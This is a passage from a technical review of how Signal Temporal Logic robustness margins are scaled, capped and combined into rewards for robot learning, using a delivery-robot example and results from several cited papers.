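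Dividing by the threshold fails when the threshold is zero. Suppose an engineer draws a safety zone of 0.5 m around every obstacle and writes "distance to the zone > 0". The requirement is unchanged, but the formula now divides by zero. A tiny threshold is nearly as bad. With a limit of 1 cm, A's margin of 0.2 m would become 20, and the predicate would almost never bind in a successful run. Adding a small constant to the denominator prevents the error, but when the threshold is zero that constant becomes the scale, and the specification does not define it.

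The result depends on where the measurement starts. If the delivery robot has a radius of 0.6 m and its software measures clearance from the centre, the limit becomes 1.1 m. The margins don't change, but A's score drops to 0.2/1.1 = 0.18, below B's 0.2. The same problem occurs with temperature. A motor at 30°C with a limit of 40°C has a normalized margin of 0.25 in degrees Celsius and 0.03 in kelvin.

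### Dividing by the coefficients

The same inequality can be written in many ways. "Clearance − 0.5 > 0" and "100 × clearance − 50 > 0" are true in exactly the same situations, but the second gives margins 100 times larger. For a linear predicate, which has the form a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + b ≥ 0, dividing by the size of the coefficients removes this difference:

normalized margin = (a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + b) / √(a₁² + a₂² + …)

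Dividing a linear predicate's margin by the norm of its coefficients gives the distance from the point to the boundary line or plane. For example, if a robot has to stay where 3x + 4y − 10 ≥ 0 and is at x = 6, y = 3, the raw margin is 20. Dividing by √(9 + 16) = 5 gives 4, the robot's distance from the boundary in metres. Multiplying the inequality by two would double the raw margin but leave the distance unchanged.

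Brim, Vejpustek and colleagues (2013), in *Robustness Analysis for Value-Freezing Signal Temporal Logic*, derive a version of this for a logic that can compare a signal with its own earlier value. They developed the logic for biological models, where a typical requirement might be that a concentration rises by at least 8. The predicate is then x − x* − 8 ≥ 0, where x* is the stored value. If the concentration rises by 10, the raw margin is 2. The formula divides this by a sum of square roots, one for each moment involved. Both are 1 here, so the normalized margin is 2/(1 + 1) = 1. This is smaller than the raw margin because errors of 1 in both readings, in opposite directions, are enough to use up a margin of 2.

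A distance is easy to interpret when all the variables are positions. It is harder when they are not, as in a rule that a car must stay at least two seconds behind the car in front:

gap − 2 × speed ≥ 0

At a gap of 50 m and a speed of 20 m/s, the raw margin is 10 m. Dividing by √(1² + 2²) gives 4.5. If the software records speed in km/h, the speed coefficient becomes 2/3.6 = 0.56. The raw margin is still 10 m, but dividing by √(1² + 0.56²) gives 8.7. The normalized margin therefore depends on the unit of speed, while the raw margin does not.

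The square root combines a coefficient for metres with one for metres per second, so it depends on how much speed is treated as equivalent to 1 m of distance. The designer has to set this equivalence by choosing a reference amount w for each variable, which makes the divisor √((a₁w₁)² + (a₂w₂)² + …). With w set to 1 m for the gap and 0.5 m/s for the speed, the normalized margin is 10/√2 = 7.1. The margin is the same if the designer uses km/h throughout for speed, but it still depends on the decision to treat 1 m and 0.5 m/s as comparable.

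Dividing by the coefficients does not change the delivery robot's margins, because each of its predicates has one variable with a coefficient of 1 or −1. B's score still falls from 0.6 to 0.04 when the battery level is expressed as a fraction. The division can also undo a deliberate correction. If a programmer writes "100 × battery fraction − 20 > 0" to get margins in percentage points, dividing by 100 turns them back into fractions.

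### One range for a whole formula

Another approach computes the ordinary robustness first and then scales the result. *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* (Peltomäki and Porres, 2025) does this for a falsifier that trains one neural network to generate test inputs and another to predict their robustness. Scaling the robustness to between 0 and 1 helps the networks learn from few tests.

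One method works out the range of each margin from the known range of each signal. For a formula with several parts, the effective range is the range of the part that set the minimum or maximum in that run. If the robustness is positive, the scaled value is the robustness divided by the upper end of the effective range. Otherwise, the scaled value is 0.

In their example, either the speed must stay below 50 for the first 10 seconds, or the engine must exceed 2700 rpm at some point in the first 30. Speed ranges from 0 to 120 and the engine from 0 to 4800 rpm, so the speed margin lies between −70 and 50 and the engine margin between −2700 and 2100. In one test the speed peaks at 5 during the first 10 seconds and the engine at 1000 rpm, which gives margins of 45 and −1700. "Or" takes the larger, 45. Dividing it by 2100, the largest value either margin could take, gives 0.02, which wrongly suggests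 that the car is about to break the rule. The effective range is that of the speed margin, so the scaled value is 45/50 = 0.9.

This corrects the size of the number but not the choice of binding predicate, which is made earlier, in raw units, so B's score still depends on the battery's unit. With the battery in percent, B's binding margin is the 0.6 m at the goal, and its scaled score is 0.6/1 = 0.6. With the battery as a fraction, the battery margin binds, and the score is 0.04/0.8 = 0.05.

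Scaling by the effective range could also lower the reward when the robot improves. Suppose the robot has 0.61 m to spare at the nearest obstacle, 0.60 m to spare at the goal and plenty of battery. The goal margin binds and the score is 0.60. If the robot stops 2 cm closer to the goal, the goal margin rises to 0.62 m and clearance binds instead. The divisor changes from 1 m to 5 m, and the score drops to 0.61/5 = 0.12. Peltomäki and Porres acknowledge that their scaled values can rank two runs differently from the raw ones, and describe the scaled value as a proportional measure of closeness to failure.

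Setting all negative values to 0 does no harm in a falsifier, which stops at the first violation. But if a policy were trained on these values, every failed run would get the same reward. Peltomäki and Porres evaluate their falsifier on standard benchmarks, but none of their six research questions is about how much the scaling contributes.

### Scales from recorded runs

A designer who has recordings of the robot can scale a margin by its typical size instead of its theoretical maximum. Atasever and colleagues do this in *Video2STL*, a method that derives STL formulas from a video. They use 70 percent of their successful robot trajectories to fit the thresholds, time limits and reward scales, and the rest to check the resulting formulas. Each formula's scale is a quantile of its absolute robustness on the fitting trajectories. A single extreme reading has little effect on, for example, the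 0.9 quantile, the value that 90 percent of the data stay below. They divide the robustness by this scale and then apply tanh, which flattens large values.

A scale like this makes different formulas comparable with each other but, like the effective range, it can't undo masking inside a formula.

The choice of recordings can also change which run scores higher. Suppose the delivery company records reference runs in an open hall, where a typical clearance margin is 2.5 m and a typical battery margin is 40 points. Dividing by these values gives A a score of 0.08 and B a score of 0.1, so B scores higher. If the recordings come from a crowded storeroom, where a typical clearance margin is 1 m, A's score rises to 0.2 and A scores higher.

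Scales taken from recordings of experts can also be very small. If expert drivers always stay 0.01 m/s below a speed limit, the typical margin is 0.01 m/s. A policy that goes 0.1 m/s over the limit then gets a normalized margin of −10, which could hide almost any other violation.

*Learning Gait-Aware Quadruped Locomotion with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Atasever, Azbijari and colleagues, 2026) uses a particularly wide mix of units. A simulated four-legged robot learns to walk, trot or bound depending on the commanded speed. The safety part of the formula limits the torque at each joint to 18 newton-metres, as well as the body's roll, pitch and height above the ground. The torque margin can reach 18, but the height margin in metres will normally be well below 1 because the robot's legs are only 0.41 m long.

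They set the thresholds using 50 recorded expert trajectories for each of three speed ranges. Each trajectory was 500 time steps long, and they discarded the first 100. For requirements that must hold throughout a time window, they set the limit on an error at a high quantile, such as the 99th percentile, so that brief disturbances are penalized only lightly. They set a minimum, such as the lowest permitted height, at a low quantile.

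According to a footnote, all scale factors and weights also come from fitting the formulas to the expert data, but the paper gives no formula for the scale factors. A reader therefore can't tell how much height equals one newton-metre in the reward. The trained robot followed speed commands successfully in every test up to 2.0 m/s and in 70 percent of tests at 2.1 m/s. Atasever and colleagues retrained it with different time windows but not with different scales, so the effect of the scales is unknown.

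In the follow-up *From LLM-Generated Specifications to Learned Quadruped Locomotion*, Atasever, Azbijari and colleagues (2026) fit the thresholds in the same way and have language models write the formulas. They then discard any formula whose median robustness on the expert data is negative, meaning the experts break it more than half the time. This test catches thresholds that are too strict but can't catch a poor scale, because the scale doesn't affect the sign of the median.

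### Scales that change during training

Without recordings, a designer can estimate the scales from the learner's own runs. But early runs tend to be poor, so the scales may need updating as the policy improves. The same trajectory can then earn different rewards at different points in training.

Suppose the delivery robot first wanders around an open area and later learns to drive between the shelves. If its typical clearance margin drops from 2.5 m to 1 m while its typical battery margin stays at 40 points, the reward switches from B to A during training, as it did between the hall and the storeroom.

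This makes the reward change during training. Many reinforcement learning algorithms estimate the total future reward from each state, and those estimates become outdated when the scale changes, as do any rewards stored from earlier runs. The training curve is also harder to read, because the average score can rise when the policy improves or when the divisor shrinks. There can also be a feedback loop, in which the policy learns to keep more clearance, the typical margin grows, and each metre of clearance adds less reward than before. The simplest remedy is to collect some early runs and fix the scales from them, but then the scales reflect an untrained policy.

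*PlatoLTL* (Cloete, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2026) updates scales without changing which policy is best. It trains policies to carry out many tasks written in linear temporal logic, whose basic statements are either true or false. The main reward depends only on whether the robot completes the task, and margins serve as hints about how close it is to the next step. The method sets the initial scale for these margins from a quantile of early training data and adjusts it as the trajectories change.

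They combine the scaled margins into a number Φ for each state, called a potential, and add the following to the reward at each step:

γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

where γ is the discount factor. The robot earns a bonus for moving to a state with a higher potential and pays it back if it returns. Over a long run, each state's potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and after discounting the two cancel. As long as Φ is bounded, all that remains is −Φ(starting state), which the policy can't affect. So for any fixed set of scales, the best policy is the one that would be best without the hints. Changing the scales can slow learning down or speed it up, but the goal stays the same.

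The method needs a separate task reward to define the goal, because if robustness itself is the objective, changing the scales changes the task. Cloete and colleagues report that their system raises success rates from near zero to between 75 and 97 percent in their hardest environment. But the system also includes a new way of representing tasks, so this result doesn't show how much the scaling contributes.

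### Replacing the margin with a prediction

All the schemes so far start from a margin, but some predicates have no useful one. A traffic rule might depend on whether two vehicles are in the same lane, meaning they share at least one lane. The count of shared lanes is a whole number, so it doesn't show whether a car is in the middle of its lane or about to leave it.

Lin, Li and Althoff (2023), in *Model Predictive Robustness of Signal Temporal Logic Predicates*, instead ask how likely a predicate is to keep its present truth value. They simulate 1,000 possible trajectories for the car over the next 1.5 seconds and count how many keep the predicate true (or false, if it is false now) at each time step. The average of these shares over the period is P. If the predicate is true now, its robustness is

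(P − lowest P) / (highest P − lowest P)

where the lowest and highest values come from a dataset of motorway recordings. If the predicate is false, the formula uses the extremes for false cases and puts a minus sign in front. Running 1,000 simulations for every decision would take too long, so they train a statistical model, a Gaussian process, to predict the result from the current positions, speeds and lane distances. The prediction takes less than 5 milliseconds on average.

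This measure also takes movement into account. A delivery robot 0.7 m from a shelf has the same clearance margin whether it is driving towards the shelf or alongside it, but it is much more likely to break the rule in the first case.

P is a probability and has no units, but the final rescaling is different for each predicate. For "in the same lane", P ranges from 0.19 to 0.99 when the predicate is true, so a change of 0.01 in P changes the robustness by about 0.01. For "brakes abruptly", P ranges only from 0.387 to 0.415, so the same change in P changes the robustness by about 0.35. How much a change in P affects each predicate's robustness therefore depends on which situations happened to occur in the recordings. A new situation can also fall outside the recorded range. If "brakes abruptly" is true and P is 0.38, the formula gives −0.25, which has the wrong sign. Lin and colleagues set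 predictions with the wrong sign to zero.

The choice of prediction period also implicitly sets a scale. A period of 1.5 seconds suits lane changes, but a delivery robot's battery barely drains in that time. Battery levels of 24 and 60 percent would both give a probability of almost exactly 1 that the battery stays above 20 percent, so trajectories A and B would score almost the same on battery. A period of several minutes would separate them, but predicting the robot's clearance that far ahead would be little better than guessing.

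Lin and colleagues report that a trajectory planner using their measure follows traffic rules more robustly than the human drivers in the recordings. They didn't use the measure to train a policy. Their choice of simulated trajectories would matter in training, because they draw the car's possible end states evenly from fixed ranges of speed and position, regardless of what its controller would do next. A policy that always keeps its lane would therefore get the same score as one that is about to leave it, if the two cars are currently moving in the same way.

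## When does an unbounded margin pay for needless caution?

The delivery robot's goal margin can't exceed 1 m and its battery margin can't exceed 80 points, but its clearance margin has no upper limit. Most robot specifications contain this asymmetry, because a robot reaches a target by reducing a distance, which can't fall below zero, and avoids an obstacle by increasing one.

Over-satisfaction means enlarging a margin that is already positive, which the specification does not require. Whether this increases a robot's reward depends on how the reward combines the margins.

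Under a pure minimum, a large clearance margin can't raise the score above the smallest margin. Trajectory C, which stops short of the goal, would still score −2.0 with a clearance margin of 50 m. With the battery in percent, the robustness of the delivery formula can't exceed 1 even for a successful run, because the goal margin can't.

In the first task in Li and colleagues' paper, with an arm and two obstacles, robustness cannot exceed 0.2 because the arm must come within 0.2 of its goal. The hand-written reward they compared it with is a weighted sum of distances and has no ceiling. When the arm is far from the goal and both obstacles, retreating one more unit changes this reward by about 2c₂ − c₁, where c₁ is the weight on the goal distance and c₂ is the weight on each obstacle distance. If c₂ is more than half of c₁, the reward keeps increasing as the arm retreats, up to the limit of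 its reach. Li and colleagues searched a grid of constants and reported the best outcome, and on this task the tuned sum did about as well as robustness. So a sum can work, but someone has to find weights that keep the arm from retreating.

### Surplus under a minimum

A minimum does reward surplus clearance while clearance is the smallest margin. In trajectory A, the clearance margin is 0.2 m and the goal margin is 0.8 m. If a wider route raised the clearance margin to 0.6 m and still ended at the same spot with plenty of battery, the score would triple, although both routes satisfy the formula. The wider route might take twice as long, but no predicate mentions time, so the delay doesn't lower the score. A deadline would change little, because a robot with 120 seconds to arrive would score the same after 110 seconds as after 40.

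The reward for extra clearance stops, at the latest, when the clearance margin reaches the highest value that the other margins can take. The scaling methods described earlier put that point in different places:

| Scaling | Highest possible robustness | Clearance beyond which more earns nothing |
|---|---|---|
| None, battery in percent | 1 | 1.5 m |
| None, battery as a fraction | 0.8 | 1.3 m |
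| Threshold normalization | 1 | 1.0 m |
| Range normalization, clearance ÷ 5 m | 1 | 5.5 m |

Range normalization here rewards the robot for extra clearance up to a distance more than five times the limit under threshold normalization. Carelessly mixing units can raise this limit much further. If the software records the goal distance in centimetres, clearance in metres and the battery in percent, the ceiling is 80, and extra clearance could earn reward up to 80.5 m.

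If a formula contains only avoidance predicates, its robustness has no upper bound. Such a formula can easily arise when a designer writes the safety rules in STL and leaves the delivery to a separate reward.

### Sums and averages

If the designer adds the margins instead of taking the minimum, surplus in one can pay for a failure in another. With the battery as a fraction, the example comes out like this:

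| Trajectory | Clearance margin | Goal margin | Battery margin | Minimum | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (direct) | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.2 | **1.4** |
| B (detour) | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.04 | 0.04 | **1.64** |
| C (never arrives) | 5.0 | −2.0 | 0.50 | −2.0 | **3.5** |

Trajectory C easily scores highest, even though it never reaches the goal region. It loses 2 points for missing the region by 2 m and gains 5 for keeping 5 m of unnecessary clearance. Averaging divides each sum by three, so the order stays the same. Changing the battery's unit to percentages doesn't help either, because the sums are then 41, 5.6 and 53.

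Raising the weight on the goal margin above 1.75 would fix this case, because A would then beat C. But if C had found a spot with a clearance margin of 50 m, the weight would have to be above 17.8. As long as clearance is unbounded, no fixed weight is large enough for every building.

Mehdipour and colleagues' arithmetic-geometric mean avoids the problem by counting positive margins as zero whenever some part of an "and" fails. For the three margins in the table, it gives C a score of −2/3, below both successful runs. Among successful runs, however, a larger margin still raises the score. *RRT$^\eta$* (2026), a motion-planning paper that uses this score, gives the example of a robot that passes an obstacle with a robustness of about 0.1 and then reaches its target region with about 0.9. If these are the two parts of an "and", the minimum is 0.1 and the averaged score is √(1.1 × 1.9) − 1 =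 0.446. A second robot that passes the obstacle with a robustness of 0.05 and reaches the target with 1.0 would score slightly higher, at 0.449, because going deeper into the target more than makes up for halving the safety margin.

### Rewards at every step

A sum over time can have the same effect as a sum over predicates. Suppose the delivery robot's reward is 10 for a completed delivery, minus 0.1 per second, plus 0.1 times its current clearance margin per second. Waiting in an open hall with a clearance margin of 5 m gives 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 per second, or 16 in 40 seconds. The five clearance margins logged on the direct route average 0.76 m, so delivering the parcel in the same 40 seconds gives 10 for the delivery, plus about 3 for clearance, minus 4 for time, or about 9. If the episode ends on delivery, the robot also misses the reward it could have received by waiting longer.

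If the designer keeps the same formula and weight but adds the clearance robustness only once, at the end of the episode, the 40-second wait earns 0.5 − 4 = −3.5 and the delivery earns 0.02 − 4 + 10 = 6.02.

Saxena, Sandeep and Jagtap (2022), in *Funnel-based Reward Shaping for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks in Reinforcement Learning*, trained robots with robustness at every step. At time t, the reward is

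robustness of the current state + γ(t) − highest possible robustness

where γ(t) is an allowance that shrinks exponentially, unrelated to the discount factor. The reward is positive when the robustness is above a floor that rises over time. Saxena and colleagues set the rate so that the floor reaches zero when the requirement takes effect. They call the narrowing band between the floor and the maximum a funnel.

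In one of their tests, a simulated wheeled robot starts at a random point and must stay in a ring between 2 and 5 units from a fixed centre, from step 300 to step 2000. Its margin is the smaller of its distances to the two edges. The trained robot stayed midway between them, 3.5 units from the centre, where the margin has its maximum of 1.5. The reward explains why. The allowance depends only on time, so in episodes of equal length it adds the same amount to every policy's total. The only difference between policies is their robustness summed over the steps, which is highest in the middle. (The allowance presumably helps the learning process itself, because in another task the robot failed to learn without it.)

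This clearly demonstrates over-satisfaction, but the study measured no disadvantage to staying in the middle. The robot had no destination inside the ring, no energy budget and no reason to go near either edge. The ring also bounds the margin, because moving away from either edge brings the robot closer to the other. Without the outer edge, the margin would keep growing as the robot moved outwards, and the highest possible robustness, which is needed to calculate the reward, would depend on the size of the simulated world.

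Saxena and colleagues also compared their method with an earlier one that tracks whether requirements are met but ignores robustness. The robot had to stay within 1 unit of a point for 200 steps. Both runs satisfied the formula and took just under four hours to train, but their policy's robustness was 0.938, compared with 0.102 for the earlier method. Saxena and colleagues count the higher robustness as a success, which is reasonable if the robot has no other task.

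Avoiding penalties can also keep a robot from doing its task when the reward doesn't come from temporal logic. *Trajectory First* (2025) describes a robot that learns to press a button under a reward that penalizes collisions. When the experimenters greatly increased the penalties, the policies trained with an existing method, Domino, stopped touching the button, and their returns fell to near zero. A method that began its search from trajectories that already earned a high reward still solved the task under the same penalties, so the Domino policies were stuck at a poor solution when a better one was available. Trajectory C under the sum is different because the robot that never arrives has the highest score of the three, so a better search wouldn't help.

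Some designers explicitly reduce the reward for surplus margin. *RefineDrive* (2026), a paper on training driving policies, computes a safety score from several factors, including clearance and time to collision. Once a trajectory passes a set of hard safety checks, its reward includes a bonus and a term for progress, and the weight of the safety score is multiplied by 1 − η, where η is between 0 and 1. At η = 0.8, extra margin adds a fifth as much reward as before. This is a way to guard against over-caution, but we can't tell from the design alone how cautious the cars would have been without it.

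### The easiest branch of an "or"

Because "or" takes the larger margin, a robot can earn a high reward by over-satisfying whichever part is easier. "If P then Q" rules have the same weakness, because the robot can stay far from satisfying P.

Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, give an example from a real robot arm that had to push a bowl of plastic fruit across a table without touching the table. They scored the runs with the rule "always, if the contact reading is above 100, the height reading is above 0.25". At each moment, the robustness is

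max(100 − contact, height − 0.25)

The contact sensor reads about 20 when the arm touches nothing and more than 500 when it touches something. A run in which the arm never reaches the bowl therefore scores about 80. In a run with contact, the first margin is below −400, so the score comes from the height margin and is close to zero. A run that pushes the bowl could match one that leaves it alone only if the height reading exceeded 80.

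Kress-Gazit and colleagues trained six policies to imitate human demonstrations and used these robustness scores only to evaluate them. They note that the scores fall into two groups because the signals have different ranges. If the rule were used as a reward, however, it would strongly favor the arm that does nothing. Adding "eventually, the contact reading is above 100" would correct this, because a run without contact would then score 20 − 100 = −80.

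The loophole also exists in true-or-false logic, where it is called vacuity. Bacchiani (2026), in *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, describes two routes across FrozenLake, a standard grid world in which the agent must reach a goal without falling into a hole. Under an extra rule, an agent that visits the "act" square must later visit the "reset" square. One route visits both squares and the other avoids "act". Both take eight moves, satisfy the whole specification and earn the same return. To tell them apart, Bacchiani's audit makes "reset" impossible and checks whether the run would still pass. If it would, the reset requirement did not contribute to the run's success.

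With a true-or-false reward, an agent that avoids the trigger scores the same as one that responds to it properly. A robustness reward can score avoidance higher, because the margin keeps growing as the signal moves away from the trigger.

### When extra margin is useful

Surplus margin is sometimes useful because a real robot has errors in its sensors, motors and model of the world. A robot that aims for a clearance of exactly 0.5 m will often end up closer than that. Donzé and Maler's guarantee means that higher robustness tolerates larger errors.

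The paper most directly in favor of rewarding robustness is by Jones, Aksaray and colleagues (2015), *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Specifications via Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a simulated robot with noisy steering in two ways, once to maximize its probability of satisfying a formula and once to maximize its average robustness. According to their abstract, robustness did better on both measures. The detailed results are more mixed:

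| Task | Trained to maximize | Probability of satisfaction | Mean robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a blue region within 20 time units, then don't revisit one for 4 | Probability | 1 | 0.229 |
| | Robustness | 1 | 0.262 |
| Enter a blue and a green region every 4 time units, over 12 units | Probability | 0 | −0.643 |
| | Robustness | 1 | 0.105 |

On the first task, the two policies tie on probability, and their small difference in robustness is well within the spread of the individual runs. The second task shows a large difference, but surplus margin didn't cause it. Jones and colleagues explain that a run that almost alternates between the regions in time gets no reward under the probability objective, so the learner searches more or less at random until it succeeds. Robustness gives "partial credit" for the near miss. That credit comes from negative margins moving towards zero, so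 a reward that ignored all surplus above zero would still provide it. Jones and colleagues add that the probability objective would do at least as well given unlimited training.

They also offer a proof that, for "eventually" formulas and under certain assumptions, the policy with the highest average robustness also has the highest probability of success. One assumption is that robustness is bounded above and below. The proof also varies the probability of success while holding fixed how deep into the target the successful runs go. It therefore doesn't cover a policy that gives up some successes to make the others deeper, like the earlier one with the higher average that fails half the time.

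Ilyes, Brudermüller and colleagues (2025), in *Ro-To-Go! Robust Reactive Control with Signal Temporal Logic*, provide better evidence on surplus margin because they measured both its benefits and its drawbacks. Their simulated robot repeatedly replans its route as its surroundings change, choosing the plan with the highest score each time, rather than learning a policy. In one task it has to cross a room within 20 seconds while avoiding two walls and a person who moves at random. It starts in a gap 0.2 m wide between the walls, so its robustness for the whole run can't exceed 0.1. Once it is through the gap, ordinary robustness gives it no reason to stay more than 0.1 m from the person. In one example, the plan passes within 0.13 m of the person.

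Ilyes and colleagues therefore propose "robustness-to-go", which scores only the part of the run that is still to come. Past requirements count only as met or broken. In the same example, the new plan keeps 0.79 m away from the person. They tested three objectives in 50 simulations each, on this task and on one where the robot has to stay within 1.5 m of a moving point. Path lengths are averages over successful runs:

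| Task | Objective | Successful runs | Path length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay near a moving point | Ordinary robustness | 40 of 50 | 5.1 m |
| | Robustness-to-go | 48 of 50 | 5.7 m |
| | Arithmetic-geometric mean | 49 of 50 | 6.9 m |
| Cross the room | Ordinary robustness | 34 of 50 | 6.0 m |
| | Robustness-to-go | 37 of 50 | 7.2 m |
| | Arithmetic-geometric mean | 36 of 50 | 7.6 m |

In the first task, robustness-to-go lengthened the path by 12 percent and produced eight more successful runs. The arithmetic-geometric mean lengthened the path by another 20 percent but produced only one more success. In the room-crossing task, the robot using the arithmetic-geometric mean kept furthest from the person, with an average closest approach of 0.40 m compared with 0.27 m for robustness-to-go, but it succeeded in one fewer run. Differences of one to three runs in 50 could easily be chance, so the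 crossing task doesn't show that the extra distance helped.

Here the ordinary minimum rewarded too little caution, because a narrow passage at the start set the minimum and later margins had no effect on the reward. Ilyes and colleagues also remark that it "can be wasteful" to satisfy a requirement more strongly once the robot has permanently met it. With robustness-to-go, their robot enters the goal region briefly and leaves, because no future disturbance can undo the visit.

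These comparisons change the whole scoring rule and involve planning rather than training. No one seems to have published an experiment that trains the same robot on the same STL formula with and without a reward for surplus clearance, and then measures travel time or progress.

A simple calculation suggests why the benefit of a larger margin should level off. Suppose the delivery robot's position error at the tightest spot follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1 m. With a planned margin of 0.2 m, the robot breaks the clearance rule there about 2.3 percent of the time. With 0.4 m, this falls to about 0.003 percent, and with 1.0 m to practically zero. Almost all the benefit comes from increasing the margin from 0.2 m to 0.4 m. But while clearance is binding, the reward rises in proportion to the margin, so going from 0.4 m to 1.0 m adds three times as much reward as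 going from 0.2 m to 0.4 m.

A larger margin makes more sense if the designer doesn't know how big the errors will be, such as when a policy trained in simulation moves to a real building or when people walk around unpredictably. It is wasteful if the likely errors are much smaller than the margin and the extra distance takes time, drains the battery or causes missed deliveries. A designer who can estimate the error can include it in the limit, for example by requiring a clearance of 0.8 m to allow for errors of up to 0.3 m. Any clearance above 0.8 m is then unnecessary by the designer's own estimate, but without a cap or a hinge, the reward still increases with clearance whenever clearance determines the minimum.

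## What do caps, hinges and tanh change?

In the last example, a clearance margin beyond about 0.4 m made the delivery robot hardly any safer but kept raising its reward. To stop this, a designer can pass each margin through a function that flattens out. Here m is the margin, and the other letters are constants that the designer picks:

| Function | Formula | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Cap | min(m, c) | Surplus above c earns nothing |
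| Two-sided clip | max(−d, min(m, c)) | Shortfalls beyond d also cost nothing more |
| Hinge | min(m, 0) | No surplus earns anything |
| Hinge with a required safety margin | min(m − r, 0) | The penalty stops only when the margin reaches r |
| tanh with scale s | tanh(m/s) | The reward levels off gradually at 1 and −1 |

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is an S-shaped curve through zero, defined as (eˣ − e⁻ˣ)/(eˣ + e⁻ˣ). Close to zero it is almost a straight line. A margin equal to s gives 0.76, twice s gives 0.96 and three times s gives 0.995. The five functions treat margins in metres as follows:

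| Margin | Cap at 0.5 | Clip at −0.5 and 0.5 | Hinge | Hinge, 0.3 m required | tanh, s = 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2.0 | −2.0 | −0.5 | −2.0 | −2.3 | −0.999 |
| −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.4 | −0.197 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.1 | 0.380 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.964 |
| 5.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 |

The cap, the clip and tanh preserve the sign of the margin, but the hinge turns every positive margin into zero. Adding a required safety margin of 0.3 m to the hinge penalizes some runs that satisfy the formula. For example, a run that meets the limit by 0.2 m gets −0.1. The effect is the same as using a plain hinge with the clearance limit raised from 0.5 m to 0.8 m.

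The hinge min(m − r, 0) is also a cap, since it equals min(m, r) − r. If the designer gives the reward once per episode, subtracting r makes no difference, because every episode loses the same amount. If the reward comes at every step, subtracting r can matter a lot. A cap of 0.3 m gives 0.3 for each extra second in open space, so it can reward the robot for taking longer, while the hinge gives 0 for those seconds. But the hinge never gives a positive reward, so a robot that keeps breaking the rule can gain by ending the episode early, for example by crashing.

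### The same function on every predicate

Suppose a designer applies one function g to every margin in a formula, and g never decreases, meaning that a larger input never gives a smaller output. Take two margins a and b, where a is the smaller. Then g(a) is no larger than g(b), so

min(g(a), g(b)) = g(a) = g(min(a, b))

The same reasoning gives max(g(a), g(b)) = g(max(a, b)). Over a finite log, "always" is a repeated minimum and "eventually" is a repeated maximum, so applying g before or after them gives the same result. The same is true of "not" only if g is odd, meaning g(−a) = −g(a). Tanh is odd, and so is a clip with limits of equal size on both sides of zero.

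Starting from the predicates, g can be moved outside each operator in the formula in turn. Applying g to all the margins therefore gives the same result as computing the ordinary robustness and applying g once at the end. Because tanh is strictly increasing, it doesn't change how any two trajectories rank. Caps, clips and hinges have flat parts, so they can create ties but can't reverse an order.

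Applying the same tanh to all the raw margins does not solve the scale problem, because changing the battery's unit still flips the ranking. With s = 1 and the battery in percent, trajectory A (the direct route) scores tanh(0.2) = 0.197 and B (the detour) scores tanh(0.6) = 0.537. With the battery as a fraction, A still scores 0.197 but B scores tanh(0.04) = 0.040.

Caps and hinges are not odd functions, so the designer first has to rewrite the formula so that no "not" remains outside a predicate. Consider the rule "if the engine is above 4000 rpm, the speed is above 20", and suppose the software caps the engine margin, rpm − 4000, at 100 and then flips its sign for the "not" implicit in the "if". At 3000 rpm the margin is −1000, which the cap doesn't change, and the flip turns it into a surplus of 1000 that should have been limited to 100.

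In practice, rounding creates an exception to the rule about rankings. Neural networks often use single-precision numbers, in which tanh comes out as exactly 1 or −1 once the margin's size exceeds about nine times s. In the earlier example, a robot that circled until its battery was almost flat scored −15 and one that never left its starting point scored −11, but after tanh with s = 1, both scores round to exactly −1.

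### What normalization did in the kernel experiments

*Learning Model Checking and the Kernel Trick for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bortolussi, Gallo and colleagues, 2022) applies a plain tanh to every predicate and leaves the other operators unchanged. The task is prediction rather than control. Given a trajectory's robustness for 1,000 formulas, a program predicts that trajectory's robustness for unseen formulas. It uses a kernel, a similarity measure that treats two formulas as alike if their robustness values agree across 10,000 random trajectories.

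Their signals mostly stay between −3 and 3, so "x is at least 10" and "x is at least 10,000,000" are both false on practically every trajectory. The first has a robustness of around −10 and the second around −10 million, but tanh maps both to almost exactly −1.

By the proof above, Bortolussi and colleagues' normalized robustness is tanh of the ordinary robustness, so it can't change which predicate determines the value. They handle differing scales separately. For simulated biological processes, they first subtract each variable's mean and divide by its standard deviation.

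They repeated the prediction experiment 1,000 times with each version:

| Measure | Ordinary robustness | With tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Median relative error, signals with three variables | 4.5% | 1.9% |
| Median absolute error, signals with three variables | 0.039 | 0.012 |
| Predictions with the correct sign, signals with one variable | 98.9% | 99.5% |

The first two rows exaggerate the improvement. The slope of tanh is never more than 1, so it shrinks absolute errors, and it shrinks relative errors too. If the true robustness is 1 and the prediction is 1.1, the error is 10 percent, but tanh turns these numbers into 0.762 and 0.800, which are only 5 percent apart. The sign is a fairer test because tanh doesn't change it. The share of predictions with the wrong sign fell from 1.1 to 0.5 percent, probably because a few formulas with enormous robustness values no longer dominate the fit. A similar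 effect might help a reinforcement learner that has to predict future rewards, but this experiment didn't train a policy.

### A separate scale for each predicate

If each predicate has its own s, the minimum becomes

min(tanh(m₁/s₁), tanh(m₂/s₂), …) = tanh(min(m₁/s₁, m₂/s₂, …))

This is normalization with the scales as divisors, followed by a tanh that doesn't change the ranking. B still ranks higher with scales from range normalization, A still ranks higher with thresholds as scales, and tanh doesn't help to choose between them.

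This is easy to overlook because tanh gives every margin the same limits. In *Learning from Demonstrations using Signal Temporal Logic*, Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis (2021) infer a reward from human demonstrations of a task. They score each demonstration by a weighted sum of its robustness values for several specifications. They write that these values can be bounded with tanh or a piecewise linear function, and that adding them is then appropriate because they are on similar scales.

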